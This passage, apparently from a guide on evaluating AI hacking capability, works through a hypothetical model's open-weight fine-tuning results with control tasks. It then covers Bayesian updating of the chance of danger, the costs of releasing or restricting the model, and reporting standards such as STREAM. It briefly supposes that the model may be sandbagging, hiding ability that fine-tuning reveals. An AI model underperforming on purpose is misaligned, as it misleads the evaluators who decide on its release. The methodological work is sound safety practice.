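Even good evaluators make setup errors. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in all 12 of its runs, but Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave it a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. If Sol had the same head start, its failures would show that the head start alone wasn't enough. If it didn't, the difference in results could come from the error, the models' abilities, or both.

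### Testing the open weights

Months later, the company considers publishing Heron and gives the team the weights. The team adds control tasks, which are equally hard but involve a made-up computer system that no public text describes. The team trains Heron on the same amount of material about the made-up system for these tasks. All scores come from the helpful-only versions with 100 million tokens.

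| Fine-tuning | Heron | Wren | Heron on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| 50 worked solutions | 33% | 9% | 3% |
| 5,000 worked solutions | 39% | 12% | 6% |
| The full $500,000 budget | 46% | 18% | 10% |
| Ten times the budget, plus 20,000 solutions that experts wrote for near-copies of the tasks | 84% | 79% | 75% |

The full-budget row supports the verdict because it matches what the adversary could do and the controls still score far lower. Heron's 46% has an interval of about 37% to 56%, entirely above the 30% threshold. The score is still rising, but the team can stop because the result is already positive.

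The bottom row overestimates the models' own capability. Wren catches up with Heron there, and Heron does nearly as well on a system it had never encountered, so both models probably learned most of what they needed from the experts' solutions.

The row with 50 solutions helps the team check its earlier verdict. Training on them raised Heron's score by 11 points and Wren's by 2, so Heron probably had some ability that the prompts had missed, through either sandbagging or poor elicitation. A hosted user might one day find a prompt that has the same effect. Heron would then score 33%, which is still below the hosted threshold of 40%, so the negative result stands, but with a smaller margin. If the company had allowed the training from the start, the team could have reported this before the launch.

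Much of the gain from 33% to 46% came from thousands of examples and a large training run, which a prompt is unlikely to replace, so the 46% doesn't overturn the hosted result.

### From a score to a probability

Before any test, the team thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The team updates these odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratios from the example at the start. In that example, the weak test flagged 30% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, and the matched test flagged 90% and 10%.

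- Weak test, negative: 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.18, or a 15% chance
- Matched test, negative: 0.25 × 0.11 = 0.028, or a 2.7% chance
- Matched test, positive: 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% chance

A quick test of the public product would have been the weak test. It would have left a 15% chance of danger, compared with about 3% after the full hosted test, even though its 3% score looks more reassuring than the hosted test's 22%. The open-weight test, like the full hosted test, was matched to its adversary, and its positive result raises the chance of danger to 69%.

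"Dangerous" means something different in each case, so the team doesn't carry the 2.7% over to the open-weight test. For simplicity, it starts again from 20%. A real team would probably start higher for open weights, because people who download Heron can do everything hosted users can and also retrain it.

Readers may disagree with the 20%. Someone who starts at 50% would end at 10% after the negative matched test and at 90% after the positive one. Someone who starts at 5% would end at about 0.6% or 32%. Readers can do this calculation themselves if the report gives the estimated error rates as well as its conclusion.

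Sorting every score into positive or negative also throws away information. A score of 39% in the hosted test would give the same 2.7% as Heron's 22%, although it should be less reassuring. With enough past results, evaluators could estimate a separate ratio for each range of scores. Few have that many results, and a ratio based on a handful of models would be very imprecise.

### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

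The company can release Heron freely or restrict it. For the hosted version, restricting means selling only to vetted customers, and for the open version it means keeping the weights private. A false alarm is restricting a harmless model, and a missed danger is releasing a dangerous one. Restricting is the cheaper choice on average when a missed danger costs more than this multiple of a false alarm:

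- Break-even multiple = chance that the model is harmless ÷ chance that it is dangerous

| Evidence | Chance of danger | Break-even multiple | If a missed danger costs 10 times a false alarm | If it costs 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 4 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Weak test, negative | 15% | 5.7 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Matched test, negative | 2.7% | 36 | Release | Restrict |
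| Matched test, positive | 69% | 0.4 | Restrict | Restrict |

If missing a danger is ten times as bad as a needless restriction, the company should host Heron without restrictions and keep its weights private. If it is a hundred times as bad, the company should restrict both hosting and the weights, even though the hosted version passed a good test, because a 2.7% chance of missing a danger then outweighs a 97.3% chance of a needless restriction.

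The weak test doesn't change the decision in either case, so the company gains nothing by running it and would do harm by trusting it. The next table gives the average total loss under different policies for 1,000 models like Heron, 200 of them dangerous, counting each false alarm as 1. The very strong test flags 99.9% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones.

| Policy | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total cost at 10 times | Total cost at 100 times |
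|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Release after passing the weak test | 140 | 8 | 1,408 | 14,008 |
| Release after passing the matched test | 20 | 80 | 280 | 2,080 |
| Release after passing the very strong test | 0.2 | 760 | 762 | 780 |
| Release after passing two independent matched tests | 2 | 152 | 172 | 352 |

Releasing every model that passes the weak test costs more than restricting everything without testing. The very strong test almost never misses a dangerous model, but it flags so many harmless ones that it saves the company little.

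If missing a danger is a hundred times worse, a second matched test is the best option in the table. The figures hold only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, so the second team should use different methods and preferably have the access that the first was refused.

The company can also choose a milder restriction. Suppose a filter that blocks hacking requests costs a fifth as much as limiting sales to vetted customers and would prevent nearly all the harm. A missed danger that costs ten times as much as limiting sales then costs fifty times as much as the filter. Fifty is above the break-even multiple of 36, so the company should sell Heron to everyone but keep the filter on.

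For the open version, the team should also give existing open models the same training before the company makes its final decision. If one of them also reached 46%, missing a danger would do much less harm.

### What the report must state

STREAM is the most detailed published standard for reports on dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts and present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Version 1 dates from August 2025 and was still current that October, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The standard has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

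Other guidance is less settled. The American standards agency NIST sought comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the International Network was still citing the draft in July. Academic papers often omit even whether a model's reasoning was switched on. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for them called VERSIO-AI, and the current version, 1.2, is open to comment.

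STREAM leaves out two things that readers of Heron's results would need. It has a criterion for a human baseline or another point of comparison, but not for a control model that received the same treatment. It also has no criterion for access that the evaluators requested and didn't get. The checklist below adds both, with entries from the hosted test.

| Item | What to state | Heron's hosted test |
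|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on | Final model, helpful-only with filters off; public product tested separately |
| Access | Everything the evaluators could see or change | Queries and full reasoning; no log-probabilities, internals or fine-tuning |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, people, time and money | Five attempts per task, up to 100 million tokens each; four people for five weeks |
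| Elicitation methods | Prompts, tools, software, sampling settings and any training data, including what the team tried and dropped | Two teams' prompts and software, chosen on 295 separate tasks |
| Controls | Scores for a control model or task under the same treatment | Wren scored 7% with the same budget and effort |
| Access refused | What the evaluators requested and didn't get, and how it could change the result | Fine-tuning, so the score assumes that Heron wasn't sandbagging |
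| Claim supported | The adversary, the threshold and when the team set it, the score with its uncertainty, and when the claim expires | 22% (interval 15–31%) against a threshold of 40% set beforehand; expires after six months or if the company offers fine-tuning |

The model version matters even if two versions share a name. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators who tested only an earlier version to estimate how much its abilities differ from those of the released version. They also want evaluators to report how many questions the model refused.

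The item on access should include limits that evaluators themselves set, such as the tighter controls on internet access that the AI Security Institute adopted in 2026. If Heron's team kept the model offline, the team should say so in its report and explain how much this might have lowered the score.

Some details, such as a working jailbreak, are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including its statement about them in the report. ISED recommends publishing a general description of the method even when the prompts have to stay secret. It also recommends disclosing the evaluators' relationship with the developer, so Heron's team should say that the company hired it.

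A report can meet all these requirements and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM measures only how well a report explains the evidence, so nobody should treat a high mark as a sign that the model is safe. If Heron's team had tested only the public product with 2.5 million tokens, it could have filled in every row honestly, and a careful reader would then have seen that the test was too weak for its adversary.

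The claim needs the most careful wording because it is the part other people will repeat. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out a structure for arguing from evidence to a claim about a model's hacking ability. STREAM calls for a statement of what result would have changed the conclusion and whether the evaluators registered this in advance. It also calls for a forecast of how the score might rise with better elicitation, covering three to six months for most models and one to two years for open-weight models.

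For the hosted version, Heron's team could write that two ordinary professionals with a jailbreak probably couldn't use Heron to solve half of these tasks in the next six months, assuming Heron wasn't sandbagging. The team could add its estimate that the chance of danger is about 3%, based on a starting estimate of 20% and its assumed error rates. For the open version, it could write that a group with $500,000 of computing and public data can raise Heron's score to about 46%, above the threshold, and that an older model with the same training reached only 18%. The team has no basis for calling Heron simply safe or dangerous.
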